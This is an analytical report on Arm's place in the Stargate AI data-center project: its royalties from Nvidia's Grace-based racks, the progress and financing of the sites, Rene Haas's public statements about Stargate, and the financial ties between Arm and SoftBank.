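# Rene Haas, Arm and SoftBank in the Stargate AI infrastructure project

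## What Arm sells and what its Stargate partnership meant

Arm Holdings, based in Cambridge, England, designs processors and for most of its history has left its customers to make and sell the chips. Rene Haas has been its chief executive since 2022. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, owned about 90% of Arm in January 2025, according to Quartz. That month, SoftBank, OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT), the software and cloud company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX launched Stargate, a venture to build data centers for OpenAI in the United States. The launch announcement listed Arm as one of five "technology partners".

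A computer in an AI data center contains two main kinds of processor. The CPU, a general-purpose processor, runs the operating system and programs and assigns work to other chips. The GPU does a very large number of simple calculations at once. Training and running an AI model consists mostly of multiplying big tables of numbers, so GPUs do most of the work. People also call GPUs accelerators, a term that covers custom AI chips too.

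Every CPU has an instruction set, a fixed list of basic commands it can carry out, such as "add these two numbers" or "fetch what is stored at this address". Software prepared for one instruction set will not run on another without conversion. The two that matter in servers are x86, which Intel and AMD use, and Arm's.

Arm's customers pay a license fee for the right to use a design, and later a royalty on each chip they ship. A customer may license a finished core, the part of a CPU that carries out instructions (a server CPU has dozens), or a compute subsystem, a tested bundle that makes up most of a chip. It may also license only the instruction set and design its own core. Some customers pay for access to a library of present and future designs. Arm (2026) reported to its shareholders that licenses and related services brought in $574 million and royalties $715 million in the quarter to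 June 2026. Since a design costs almost nothing to sell again, Arm kept about 97 cents of each dollar of revenue as gross profit.

### The January 2025 announcement

President Trump presented Stargate at the White House on 21 January 2025, his first full day in office, alongside OpenAI's Sam Altman, SoftBank's Masayoshi Son and Oracle's Larry Ellison, as Fortune (2025) reported. SoftBank's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), which the two lead partners released the same day, describes Stargate as a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" in AI infrastructure for OpenAI, with $100 billion to be deployed immediately. The partners were still finalizing agreements and looking for sites beyond the first one in Texas.

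SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX were to put in the initial equity. SoftBank took financial responsibility and OpenAI operational responsibility, and Son became chairman. The "key initial technology partners" were Arm, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and OpenAI. Arm was not one of the equity funders, so under the announced terms it put in no money itself, though its majority owner, SoftBank, did.

Arm's name appears only once in the text, in the list, with no contract, number of chips or task specified. Oracle, Nvidia and OpenAI, by contrast, were to "closely collaborate to build and operate this computing system", and a separate paragraph covers OpenAI's growing use of Microsoft's cloud.

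Arm was probably on the list partly because its owner, SoftBank, was one of the two companies issuing the announcement. But Arm also had a decent technical claim to be there, because the Nvidia machines that Stargate's builders wanted to buy already contained Arm CPUs. That also makes the missing contract matter less than it seems to. Arm may have had a private agreement, but it could earn money from Stargate without one as long as Nvidia sold the machines.

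### From a design to a data hall

Neoverse V2 is a CPU core from the family that Arm designs for data centers. Nvidia licensed it and built a CPU called Grace, which has 72 of these cores. Nvidia sells Grace Blackwell, which joins each Grace to two Blackwell GPUs on one board, with a direct link fast enough that the GPUs can also use the memory attached to the CPU.

A full GB200 NVL72 rack holds 36 Grace CPUs and 72 GPUs wired to work as one large machine. At Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas, Oracle installs the racks and OpenAI uses the computing power. Arm deals with neither company over these chips. Nvidia owes Arm a royalty once it ships the chip, and Arm records the revenue that quarter, regardless of which data hall receives the rack or whether that hall has power yet.

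While the GPUs do the heavy arithmetic, the CPU reads training data from storage, arranges it in batches, and starts each calculation on the GPUs. It also handles network traffic and saves the state of the model at intervals, so that a crash does not lose weeks of work. If the CPU is too slow, very expensive GPUs sit idle.

The CPU's share of the work also grows when a model acts as an agent, carrying out a long task by itself and repeatedly calling other software. Searching, running code and opening files are all ordinary CPU jobs. On Arm's results call for the last quarter of fiscal 2026, management made this its main argument for selling more CPUs and forecast that data centers would need more than four times today's CPU capacity, according to StatementDog's transcript, *ARM Holdings PLC (ARM) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. Arm has an interest in that forecast, though agents do add work for CPUs.

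Nvidia's next CPU, Vera, still uses Arm's instruction set, but Nvidia designed the core itself. Each Vera has 88 cores, compared with Grace's 72, so a rack with 36 Veras has 3,168 cores, about a fifth more than with Grace. Software written for Grace still runs on Vera. Arm reported in July 2026 that Vera was in full production and repeated a claim that it performs up to 50% better than unnamed "comparable x86 systems".

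With the switch, more Arm-compatible cores in a rack need not mean more money for Arm, because a customer that designs its own cores has done more of the work and usually pays a lower royalty per chip. But Vera can be used in more places than Grace. Haas explained on Arm's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that Nvidia now offers a mix-and-match system, NVLink Fusion, in which Vera can be paired with another company's accelerator. Another company's Arm CPU can also be paired with Rubin, the GPU that Nvidia designed to go with Vera.

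### One gigawatt, counted in Arm cores

Builders measure the largest data centers by the electricity they draw, in gigawatts. A Grace Blackwell rack draws about 120 kilowatts, which is enough for a rough count:

- one rack: 36 CPUs × 72 cores = 2,592 Arm cores
- one gigawatt: 1,000,000 kW ÷ 120 kW ≈ 8,300 racks
- CPUs per gigawatt: 8,300 × 36 ≈ 300,000
- cores per gigawatt: about 21.6 million

Cooling, power conversion and other equipment also use power, which this estimate ignores. If they use a quarter as much as the racks, a one-gigawatt site has 800 megawatts left for computing, and the count falls to about 6,700 racks and 240,000 CPUs.

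By July 2026, Arm's customers had shipped 500 million Neoverse cores in nine months. A full gigawatt of Grace Blackwell systems contains about 4% of that number. Stargate is an enormous building project but a modest customer for Arm when measured by the number of cores.

The 300,000 figure isn't enough to calculate Arm's income per gigawatt, because the royalty rate Nvidia pays is secret. It also isn't clear what price a percentage royalty would apply to, since Nvidia sells Grace inside a much more expensive machine. Rates also differ by design. Arm's finance chief, Jason Child, said on the July call that phone royalty rates depend on the generation of the technology and on whether the customer took a compute subsystem.

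Accounting is another obstacle, because when a customer pays up front to reduce its future royalties, or commits to a minimum, Arm counts that money as license revenue. A chip could then ship to a Stargate data center and add little or nothing to Arm's royalty revenue that quarter. On the other hand, the count leaves out the Arm cores in the rack's networking chips, which move data between machines.

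Two invented royalty rates give a rough sense of the size. At $20 per CPU, Arm would earn a one-time $6 million from one gigawatt. At $200, it would earn $60 million, less than a tenth of its royalty revenue in a single quarter. The true rate could fall outside this range, but it would have to be surprisingly high for a single gigawatt to matter much to Arm.

### Where the route breaks

In November 2025, Arm told its shareholders that five new Stargate sites were "all anchored on Arm as a strategic compute platform" (Arm, 2025). That description is fair, if grand, for data halls full of Grace Blackwell systems, but it fits OpenAI's orders as a whole much less well.

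Nvidia is not a guaranteed route for Arm, because a buyer can fill a data center with Nvidia GPUs without pairing them with Arm CPUs. Nvidia also sells its GPUs on boards that server makers pair with Intel or AMD processors, and in September 2025 Intel agreed to build x86 CPUs for Nvidia's AI systems.

AMD is the larger gap for Arm. In October 2025 OpenAI contracted for up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, the first of them due in the second half of 2026. AMD's Helios rack for these GPUs uses its own EPYC processors, which are x86, so Arm gets no CPU royalty from it. At the density of the Grace Blackwell racks, 6 gigawatts would have included about 1.8 million Grace CPUs. Arm may still collect some royalties on networking in the AMD systems, since Child said on the July call that nearly all the leading networking products contain Arm technology.

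The same month, OpenAI and Broadcom announced 10 gigawatts of custom accelerators, which OpenAI designs and develops with Broadcom. The announcement covered the accelerators and Broadcom's networking gear but did not specify a CPU. Haas's remarks on that call suggest it is the Arm AGI CPU, the first chip Arm sells under its own name. He said OpenAI had signed up for the chip, largely for "head node type applications". A head node is the CPU machine that controls a group of accelerators.

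Haas did not say which accelerators. Nvidia's big racks come with its own Grace or Vera CPUs and AMD's with EPYC, so the Broadcom chip is the obvious candidate, but this is an inference, and OpenAI could use more than one CPU supplier. If it is right, Arm would sell a whole chip there instead of collecting a royalty on someone else's, and the 10 gigawatts might earn it more than the Nvidia halls do. The orders outside Nvidia may therefore include Arm's best opportunity, although they also include its clearest loss.

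### What data centers pay Arm so far

Arm-based machines rose from 15% of servers at the top cloud companies in 2024 to more than 50% in 2025, and Arm expects more than 60% by the end of 2026. These figures come from Arm's November 2026 results for the quarter to September, as reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Arm第二财季营收14.43亿美元增27%，GAAP净利润1.30亿美元降45%* (2026). The 2025 share slightly exceeded the "nearly 50%" Arm had forecast a year earlier. The figures probably count only newly installed servers, because a jump that size in one year would be very hard to believe for all the servers these companies own.

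Stargate also did not drive the rise. Arm attributes it to the chips that Google, Amazon and Microsoft design for their own clouds, and to Nvidia's systems. Spending on AI servers has also shifted toward Arm. The research firm IDC, which Arm cited in July, found that buyers now spend more on Arm-based servers with accelerators than on x86 servers with accelerators. That measure somewhat overstates Arm's position, because GPUs account for most of the price of these servers.

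Data-center royalties are growing quickly from a small base. They doubled from a year earlier, according to 凤凰网, but total royalties rose only 8%, to $670 million, because expensive memory chips had hurt phone sales. On the July call, Child had forecast growth in the low teens. Most of the 27% rise in total revenue came from licensing deals (Hsiao, 2026, *Arm's quarterly revenue rises 27% as licensing outpaces smartphone-weighed royalties*).

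Arm gives no dollar figure for data-center royalties, but the growth rates allow a rough estimate. AlphaSense's *ARM Holdings PLC Earnings*, a summary of the November call, reports that royalties from cars, robots and other physical machines rose 50%, while those from phones, PCs and similar devices were about flat. Total royalties rose by $50 million, from $620 million. If phone and PC royalties did not change, data centers and physical machines produced the whole increase. Data-center royalties doubled, so they were at most about $50 million in the same quarter a year earlier and are at most about $100 million now.

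This ceiling is approximate, because phones and PCs make up so much of the total that a 3% dip in their royalties, which could still be called flat, would raise it by about $30 million. Even then, data centers would account for less than a fifth of Arm's royalties. According to AlphaSense's summary, Amazon, Google and Microsoft pay the most in data center royalties, and Nvidia is catching up quickly. Any royalties Arm has earned from Stargate's Grace Blackwell racks are only part of Nvidia's share.

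## What Haas has said about Stargate, and how it has held up

Haas began promoting Stargate as soon as it launched. Flaherty's *ARM boost in $100bn Stargate data centre project*, on the trade site eeNews Europe, quoted him calling it "probably the largest infrastructure investment in history". He said it would need a lot of land, computing and power, and that the partners had a lot of work to do on permits and on getting regulators to move faster.

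On 22 January 2025, the day after the White House event, Haas told Bloomberg Television that the financial backing was "quite solid". The same day he told CNBC that the partners were still working out the finances, according to Investing.com's *Arm Holdings stock surges following CEO comments on Stargate* (2025). Both statements can be true, but anyone who saw only the first interview got a rosier picture. Arm's shares rose 14% that day. Investing.com credited the CNBC interview, but the launch of a $500 billion project involving Arm probably had more to do with it.

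Two weeks later, on Arm's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), a Morgan Stanley analyst asked what Stargate would add to Arm's sales and long-term earnings. Haas replied that Arm, through Nvidia's Grace, would be "the CPU of choice for the initial configurations", but gave no revenue figure. He also said that "$100 billion will be invested immediately".

Arm's shares fell more than 4% the next morning. Haas returned to CNBC, called Stargate "an amazing opportunity" and said he saw no slowdown in AI orders. Zafar reported in *Arm CEO Stresses AI Demand Is Accelerating As Stock Dips 4%* that investors were nervous because the Chinese company DeepSeek had just shown that it could build good models cheaply. Haas answered that DeepSeek had built on the most advanced existing models, so somebody still had to pay for those. He said cheaper models would also help Arm by running on more phones and other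 small devices. He may well be right, but if Arm benefits from both expensive and cheap AI, his optimism is weak evidence about Stargate.

The "CPU of choice" claim has held up best. OpenAI (2025) reported that Oracle began delivering Grace Blackwell racks to Abilene that June. The site's builder, Crusoe, has disclosed 50,000 Blackwell GPUs per building. With eight buildings and one Grace CPU for every two GPUs, Abilene would hold about 200,000 Arm-based CPUs. However, Haas was careful to limit his claim to "initial configurations", which did not cover later orders, and OpenAI's subsequent AMD order uses x86 CPUs.

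### Where the money came from

Elon Musk, who runs the rival AI company xAI, said right after the launch that Stargate's backers didn't have the money. Sam Altman denied it. The Information then reported that SoftBank and OpenAI had each committed $19 billion for a 40% stake, and that Oracle and MGX would each contribute $7 billion. That adds up to $52 billion, about half of what the partners had promised to deploy immediately and a tenth of the full $500 billion.

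Most of the rest was to be debt. IEEE ComSoc's *Can the debt fueling the new wave of AI infrastructure buildouts ever* (2025) put the expected mix at about 70% debt and 10% equity. Lenders to such projects mostly look at who will rent the data center and for how long, because the rent repays the loan. So the backing depended at least as much on OpenAI's future income, which was uncertain in January 2025, as on SoftBank's cash.

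SoftBank was slow to raise its share of the money. In May 2025, Bloomberg reported that SoftBank had no financing template yet and had not held detailed talks with banks or other investors, according to PYMNTS's *SoftBank's Stargate AI Investment Could Be Grounded by Tariff Worries*. In August, SoftBank's finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, conceded that Stargate was taking longer than expected. "Concrete" negotiations over SoftBank's first site had not begun, according to Bloomberg Law's *SoftBank Concedes Stargate Project With OpenAI Needs More Time* (2025).

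Construction at Abilene went ahead in the meantime, financed mostly by other companies' borrowing. Crusoe and two investment firms develop the site and lease it to Oracle, and JPMorgan Chase agreed in May 2025 to lend $2.3 billion for it. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in an interview during a visit to the site that companies like Oracle were "putting their balance sheets to work", while OpenAI would pay operating expenses once the data centers were online (Newsio, *Sam Altman on OpenAI's 850 billion in planned buildouts*, 2025).

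Haas's January 2025 assessment, "quite solid," was therefore too generous. Money did arrive, but most of it came outside the arrangement he was vouching for. SoftBank, the venture's financial lead, was also Arm's majority owner, so Haas was very unlikely to question its finances on television.

Haas's claim of "$100 billion immediately", which repeated the launch announcement, was wrong. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks data centers through satellite images, permits and company statements, estimates in *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* that the whole Abilene site had cost $31.2 billion by November 2026, 21 months after Haas spoke. That excludes spending on unfinished sites, so the total may be much higher by now.

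Despite the "largest in history" remark, Stargate's budget is no longer exceptional next to what one big cloud company spends. Spread over four years, $500 billion is $125 billion a year. By March 2026, Haas was citing capital spending of $200 billion by Amazon and the same amount by Google. Those budgets cover many projects, so Stargate could still be the largest single one.

### Planned, under construction and running

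On 23 September 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced five more sites. OpenAI said that these, together with Abilene and some projects with the cloud company CoreWeave, brought planned capacity to nearly 7 gigawatts and investment over the next three years to more than $400 billion. It expected to secure the full $500 billion and 10 gigawatts by the end of 2025, ahead of schedule. Haas appeared on CNBC the next day as a Stargate technology partner. CNBC's *Arm CEO* (2025) headlined the interview with his remark that AI demand was still climbing.

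Demand was climbing, but plans and contracts were growing much faster than working data centers. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found that seven US sites had a combined planned capacity of more than 9 gigawatts, but only Abilene was running. The table adds Epoch AI's later findings for the first two sites. Capacity here means power for the whole facility, including cooling.

| Site | Planned capacity | Latest state | Hardware owner |
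|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Running; last two of eight buildings estimated complete, November 2026 | Oracle |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Under construction, nothing running, July 2026 | Oracle |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Foundation work, April 2026 | Oracle |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Foundation work, April 2026 | Oracle |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Foundation work, April 2026 | Oracle |
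| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Steel frame and roofing on first building, April 2026 | SoftBank |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Some land cleared, April 2026 | SoftBank |

Abilene's 1.2 gigawatts corresponds to 824 megawatts for the computers alone. Oracle said in September 2026 that it had delivered six buildings, or 618 megawatts. Epoch AI extrapolated its figure for the last two buildings from how long an earlier one took. Epoch AI has been too early before. In April it reported about twice the capacity that was running, and its *Changelog* records the correction five days later, after a post by Oracle.

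If the November estimate is right, about an eighth of the capacity planned at these seven sites is running. The slowest is Lordstown, which OpenAI said in September 2025 was on track to operate in 2026. Seven months later, Epoch AI could see no large-scale data center construction there. The site is mainly a factory for servers and data center equipment, which SoftBank runs with the manufacturer Foxconn. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* describes the second Texas site as of July. The developer had promised the first building there for late 2026.

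It is hard to see what role the joint venture that Trump presented in January 2025 plays at the sites in this list. Epoch AI names Oracle or SoftBank as the hardware owner at every site, and outside developers are constructing most of the buildings. The joint company may hold stakes that aren't public, but the sites visibly share a customer, OpenAI, and the Stargate name. By September 2025 OpenAI was calling Stargate its "overarching AI infrastructure platform", a description broad enough to include the CoreWeave projects.

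OpenAI had also planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts, but moved the planned expansion to other locations. Microsoft took up the neighboring 900-megawatt site.

### The Ohio campus

On 17 August 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a 20-year lease on about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity in Pike County, Ohio. The landlord is SB Energy, a SoftBank company that will build, own and operate the data center. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, used the 10-gigawatt figure usually given for the project. That figure seems to refer to the power supply, and the 8 gigawatts to the computers it serves.

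OpenAI's lease is for the Ohio site announced in March 2026, which is separate from Lordstown. Newsday reported that the March plan was for a 10-gigawatt data center at the former Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, a uranium enrichment plant in Pike County. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* traces the project from the March announcement to the lease announcement.

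The campus is still mostly a plan. The first 800 megawatts should be available in 2028, and construction would run through 2032. OpenAI made the whole project conditional on permits, environmental reviews and financing. Its announcement did not use the Stargate name, so whether to count Pike County as part of Stargate is a judgment call. Including it would roughly double Stargate's planned total but would not change the capacity now operating.

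OpenAI pays nothing until finished capacity is ready to lease, so someone else bears the risk until then. Nvidia is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy and providing credit support for the land, power and buildings behind the first 4.25 gigawatts. It has also reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI drops the lease and no other tenant takes its place, paying up to $105 billion if the site then has to be sold for less than its value. A guarantee that large suggests financiers weren't willing to rely on OpenAI's promise of 20 years' rent. In return, the campus will use only Nvidia's AI computing systems. Arm could collect royalties on Nvidia's CPUs there but may have little chance to sell its own chip.

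Haas became vice chairman of SoftBank Group on 1 December 2026 while continuing to run Arm, under the arrangements described in TechPowerUp's *Arm CEO Rene Haas Affirms Long-Term Commitment to Lead Company's Next Phase*. Anything he says about Stargate from now on therefore comes from an officer of SoftBank, the company led by Stargate's chairman. In Fox's *Arm CEO Haas highlights synergy between SoftBank and Arm on AI compute*, he described data centers, energy and computing as areas where the interests of Arm and SoftBank meet.

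### What could run short

In 2026, Haas has spoken more about what could hold AI construction back. According to Arm, he told the Financial Times at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January that AI was in "the first 10 minutes" of a 90-minute football match. He also argued that running AI only from the cloud was unsustainable and that more of the work would have to move to phones, cars and robots. He named high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside a GPU, as a bottleneck.

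He went into more detail in a March interview with the technology analyst Ben Thompson (*An Interview with Arm CEO Rene Haas About Selling Chips*). Memory makers had shifted production toward high-bandwidth memory, leaving less ordinary memory just as demand for CPUs was increasing the need for it. Haas said Arm would have given investors a higher forecast for its new chip if more memory had been available.

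He was less worried about getting that chip made at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced processors, because a partner had secured the capacity. For the industry, though, he listed TSMC's capacity and gas turbines among the possible limits. If one key supplier decides not to expand, everyone slows down, and he pointed out that turbine makers like GE Vernova and Mitsubishi don't normally build factories well ahead of demand to supply another 5 to 10 gigawatts.

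*Arm CEO* (Holloway, 2026) reports that Haas returned to CNBC in September 2026 and said that chip supply, rather than demand, was limiting growth. Arm's weak phone royalties show that the memory shortage is real, but a chief executive also has a reason to blame supply, since a shortage sounds much better to shareholders than weak demand.

At least three of Stargate's seven US sites will burn natural gas on the premises, which lets them avoid the long wait for a grid connection. Two of these, Abilene and Shackelford County, are in Texas. Abilene's first buildings needed an air permit to burn gas on site. Satellite images from September 2025 showed five turbines in place there and five more being installed, and the power plant looked complete by March 2026. The Shackelford County site is to run entirely on its own gas plant, at a planned 2 gigawatts.

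So far, the Texas builders have found turbines and have mostly dealt with scarce power by generating more of it. Pike County will be a harder test because the March plan there included 9.2 gigawatts of gas generation. Haas thought manufacturers would hesitate to prepare for that much new turbine capacity, and this one campus could need it. The first 800 megawatts can rely largely on the existing grid, so a turbine shortage might not appear until after 2028.

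The Abilene site doesn't show whether Haas was right to worry about permits, because crews began clearing the land in mid-2024, before Stargate was publicly announced. Some of the resistance since then has been local. Lordstown has banned future data centers, and residents have opposed the Michigan site.

Haas also told Thompson that power efficiency in data centers used to be "nice to have" but had become existential, because AI agents need several times as many CPUs and operators don't want to take any power away from the GPUs to run them. Suppose CPUs use 50 megawatts of a one-gigawatt site. Four times as many would use 200 megawatts. If each did the same work on half the power, roughly the advantage Haas claims for Arm over x86, they would use 100 megawatts, leaving the other 100 for GPUs.

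That saving would be worth a substantial sum. SB Energy plans to spend $33 billion on the Ohio power plant, or about $3.6 billion per gigawatt if that pays for the 9.2 gigawatts in the March plan. At that price, 100 megawatts of generation costs about $360 million. The gas plants therefore support Haas's point that power has become precious, although "existential" overstates the problem when builders can still buy more power. Haas was also promoting Arm's main selling point in the week the company announced its own data center chip. Stargate's Grace Blackwell racks already achieve the saving over x86.

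Stargate gives less support to his argument against cloud-only AI, because OpenAI is committing to enormous central data centers for decades. Haas put the argument more mildly in March, when he told Thompson that as long as AI models keep their present basic design, he expected a lot of computing in data centers and "some level" of it on devices. His January and March statements are compatible, but his emphasis changed with what Arm was selling. In January Arm was presenting itself as the company whose designs are in everything from phones to robots, and by March it had a server chip to launch.

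### A pause in spending, and Stargate UK

Thompson asked Haas whether all this investment worried him. Haas said that inflated valuations come and go, and that he worried less about whether the spending would pay off than about whether builders could get all the parts. He would not be surprised by a pause while companies "calibrate." But he saw no way to call it a bubble over five to ten years, because machines that think as well as people and make people more productive were not going to be a fad.

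The last step doesn't follow, because even if AI is here to stay, the people who paid for the first data centers could lose heavily if they built too early, borrowed too much or rented to the wrong tenant. For Stargate, the main risk is that OpenAI's income won't cover its leases, which could happen even if AI is useful in general. Haas's shorter-term guess has held up better, because OpenAI paused one of its projects within weeks.

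OpenAI had announced Stargate UK in September 2025 with Nvidia and the British data center company Nscale. It was small by Stargate's standards. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* describes up to 8,000 GPUs in early 2026, possibly growing to 31,000, to let public services and regulated industries run its models on computers in Britain. Arm was again a technology partner. Jesaitis, in *Arm's Foundational Role in Defining the UK's AI Leadership*, wrote that Arm was "delivering the compute platform and software ecosystem" for it. OpenAI described a smaller role for Arm, noting that its designs form part of Grace Blackwell.

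OpenAI paused the project on 9 April 2026. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it would go ahead when regulation and energy costs made long-term investment possible, and that the company was cutting back its spending before a stock market listing. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK* singled out copyright among the regulatory concerns and suggested that wider uncertainties may have driven the decision. As far as is publicly known, the project is still paused.

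Arm loses very little from the pause. Even 31,000 GPUs would have come with about 15,500 Grace CPUs, less than a tenth of the number at Abilene. OpenAI signed the Ohio lease four months later, so the pause wasn't the start of a general retreat. If high energy prices were the main reason for it, that would help explain the choice of Ohio, where a partner was willing to build a $33 billion power plant.

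## Arm's place in Masayoshi Son's plan for superintelligence

Masayoshi Son sees Stargate as one part of a larger plan to bring about artificial superintelligence (ASI). He defined ASI in a June 2025 letter to SoftBank Group shareholders as AI that surpasses the human brain, and has said elsewhere that it would do so by a factor of 10,000. He gives no test in his letters for when ASI has arrived, so it will be hard to tell whether he has succeeded.

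Son wants SoftBank to become the "No. 1 platform provider" for artificial superintelligence (ASI) within ten years. He defines a platform provider as a company at the core of an industry, such as Google, Apple or Amazon, that becomes more profitable as it grows. He expects a few leading ASI companies to together generate about ¥1,300 trillion a year by 2035 (roughly $9 trillion at the letter's exchange rate), at least 5% of world GDP, with profit margins approaching 50%. SoftBank's sales in the year to March 2026 were about $49 billion, according to SoftBank Group's *Financial Report 2026* (2026).

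A platform company usually owns something that others have to build on. Arm fits that description best among SoftBank's holdings, because programmers worldwide write software for its instruction set. ChatGPT may become a platform too, but SoftBank has only a minority stake in OpenAI.

### Two engines, then four corners

In the 2025 letter, Son called Arm and OpenAI the "two essential engines" of the plan and said he was "going all in". Arm also made up 51% of SoftBank's net asset value, which is the value of its shareholdings minus its net debt, according to a chart from SoftBank Group (2025). Son's main argument for Arm at that point was how widely its designs were used. Customers had shipped more than 325 billion Arm-based chips, and the designs had spread from phones to cars and cloud servers.

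A year later, in *CEO Message*, Son (2026) listed AI models, chips, infrastructure and robots as the four areas to secure. He compared them to the four corners of an Othello board, where a player who takes the corners can turn the game quickly. SoftBank's net asset value had risen from ¥31 trillion to ¥74 trillion, and he set a target of ¥1 quadrillion for 2042. That requires growth of almost 18% a year for 16 years. SoftBank managed about 22% a year over the previous 16, though from a far smaller base.

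The Othello comparison fits Arm better than it fits OpenAI. No player can flip a corner piece, and SoftBank's control of Arm is nearly that secure. But OpenAI can buy chips from SoftBank's competitors and rent data centers from other companies, and it does both.

Arm had been one of two main parts of Son's plan and was now one of four, but his argument for Arm's importance had become more specific. He wrote that chatbots and image generators relied on GPUs in the first phase of AI. He expected that in the second phase, AI agents would carry out long tasks by themselves, and the CPUs that run whole systems would become a "cornerstone".

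### Do agents need Arm?

The technical part of this argument is sound, since agents do add work for CPUs. Sales are also consistent with it. Arm reported that data center royalties more than doubled year over year in the quarter to June 2026, and they doubled year over year in the next quarter too. But cloud companies were already replacing x86 servers with Arm-based ones for ordinary work, so it's unclear how much of the growth came from agents.

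In *软银、Arm*, a favorable analysis from the broker Bernstein, Hwang and Lin estimate that agents use 1,000 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) as earlier AI. GPUs do most of the work of producing tokens, so the estimate is better evidence for more computing in general than for a shift toward CPUs.

Even if AI agents need many more CPUs, Arm will benefit only if buyers choose its instruction set and it earns a decent amount on each chip. OpenAI's AMD order, which includes x86 CPUs, shows that buyers can choose another instruction set, and Nvidia probably pays Arm a lower royalty rate on Vera than on Grace.

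The plan also assumes that OpenAI will do very well. Hwang and Lin put its annualized revenue at $25 billion in March 2026, more than ten times the level of two years before, but OpenAI has promised to rent data centers for decades. Arm depends less on OpenAI's success than SoftBank does, because if another company's agents win, they will also run on CPUs, many of which could be Arm-based.

### How the parts are meant to fit

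SoftBank bought Graphcore, a British designer of AI accelerators, in July 2024. In November 2025 it bought Ampere, an American company that designs Arm-based server CPUs, and borrowed $6.5 billion to do so. With Arm, the two companies give Son engineers who can design CPUs and accelerators, the two main kinds of processor in an AI data center. Since March 2026 Ampere has had an agreement to do development work for Arm, but the work is small so far. Arm's *Form 6-K* (2026) records a cost of $5 million for April to June.

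Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that Son hoped to raise up to $100 billion for an AI chip venture code-named Izanagi, which would compete with Nvidia. Son doesn't mention Izanagi in either letter. However, Arm's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026) lists SoftBank's "AI Compute segment" as a customer, alongside Nvidia and Amazon. SoftBank is presumably developing chips with Arm's help, but it is only a guess that these are Izanagi under another name.

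Son has the Ohio campus for infrastructure and plans 5 gigawatts of data centers in France. For robots, SoftBank agreed in October 2025 to buy the robotics business of ABB, a leading maker of industrial robots, and expected to complete the purchase in late 2026. In the finished system, OpenAI's models would run in SoftBank's data centers on chips that SoftBank's companies designed, and some of the models would control robots.

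Little of that system exists yet. Graphcore has no visible part in OpenAI's accelerator orders, and SoftBank's own Ohio campus, its biggest site, is reserved for Nvidia's systems. If SoftBank had integrated its companies, it would surely want to install its own chips there.

### The money between them

The companies are much more closely connected through money.

| Payer | Recipient | What for | Amount |
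|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | OpenAI | Shares | About $64.6 billion committed by spring 2026 |
| OpenAI | SB Energy, a SoftBank company | Rent for the Ohio campus | Undisclosed; first capacity due in 2028 |
| Nvidia | Arm | Royalties on Arm-based CPUs | Undisclosed |
| A SoftBank subsidiary | Arm | Licenses and design services | $704 million booked in the year to March 2026 |
| Lenders | A SoftBank subsidiary | Loan against Arm shares | $20 billion borrowed by March 2026 |

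The Next Web (2026) reported that SoftBank had taken out a $40 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan to be replaced by longer-term money, for its latest investment in OpenAI. It put SoftBank's total commitment at $64.6 billion for a stake of about 13%, while Hwang and Lin put the stake at 11%. In September 2026 SoftBank borrowed another $11.87 billion for OpenAI, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026).

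SoftBank is also an important customer of Arm. In the year to March 2026, Arm booked $704 million in revenue from a SoftBank subsidiary, up from $145 million the year before. The subsidiary accounted for 14% of Arm's revenue that year, and the increase made up about 61% of Arm's revenue growth. Without this business, Arm's revenue would have grown by 9% instead of 23%, assuming the engineers involved would not have brought in revenue from other work.

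The effect on licensing was even larger. Haas (2026), in *Message from Arm CEO*, told SoftBank's shareholders that license and other revenue grew by 25% to $2,307 million, and credited "strong demand for next-generation chip designs" and multi-year agreements. He didn't mention SoftBank's share. If all of SoftBank's payments belong in this category, where Arm's management puts them, license revenue from other customers fell by about 5%.

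A few big deals can move Arm's total license revenue, so one year is a short period for judging it. AlphaSense reports that SoftBank contributed $209 million in July to September 2026, up 17%, and that Arm expects about the same amount each quarter. Total license revenue rose 50%, so revenue from other customers must have grown by about two-thirds. SoftBank's $209 million was well above Arm's royalties from all the world's data centers, which were probably no more than $130 million that quarter. Arm therefore earns much more from its work for SoftBank, Stargate's lead financier, than from the machines in Stargate's data centers.

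By the end of March 2026, Arm had booked $849 million in revenue from SoftBank over two years but had collected only about $200 million. The remaining $646 million was a contract asset, meaning revenue that Arm had recorded but could not yet bill for. In the next quarter, that balance fell to $577 million even though Arm booked another $193 million, so SoftBank seems to have paid roughly $260 million.

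### Borrowing against Arm

A SoftBank subsidiary first borrowed $8.5 billion against Arm shares in September 2023, the month Arm went public. During the year to March 2026 it borrowed another $11.5 billion and extended the loan to September 2027. Bloomberg Law's *SoftBank Seeks $5 Billion Margin Loan Backed by Arm Stock* (2025) reported that SoftBank was negotiating one such loan to buy more OpenAI shares, so at least some of the new money probably paid for those shares. A later headline from Insider Monkey's *SoftBank Is Raising $11 Billion for OpenAI* puts the facility at $25 billion, which may include money SoftBank can borrow but hasn't.

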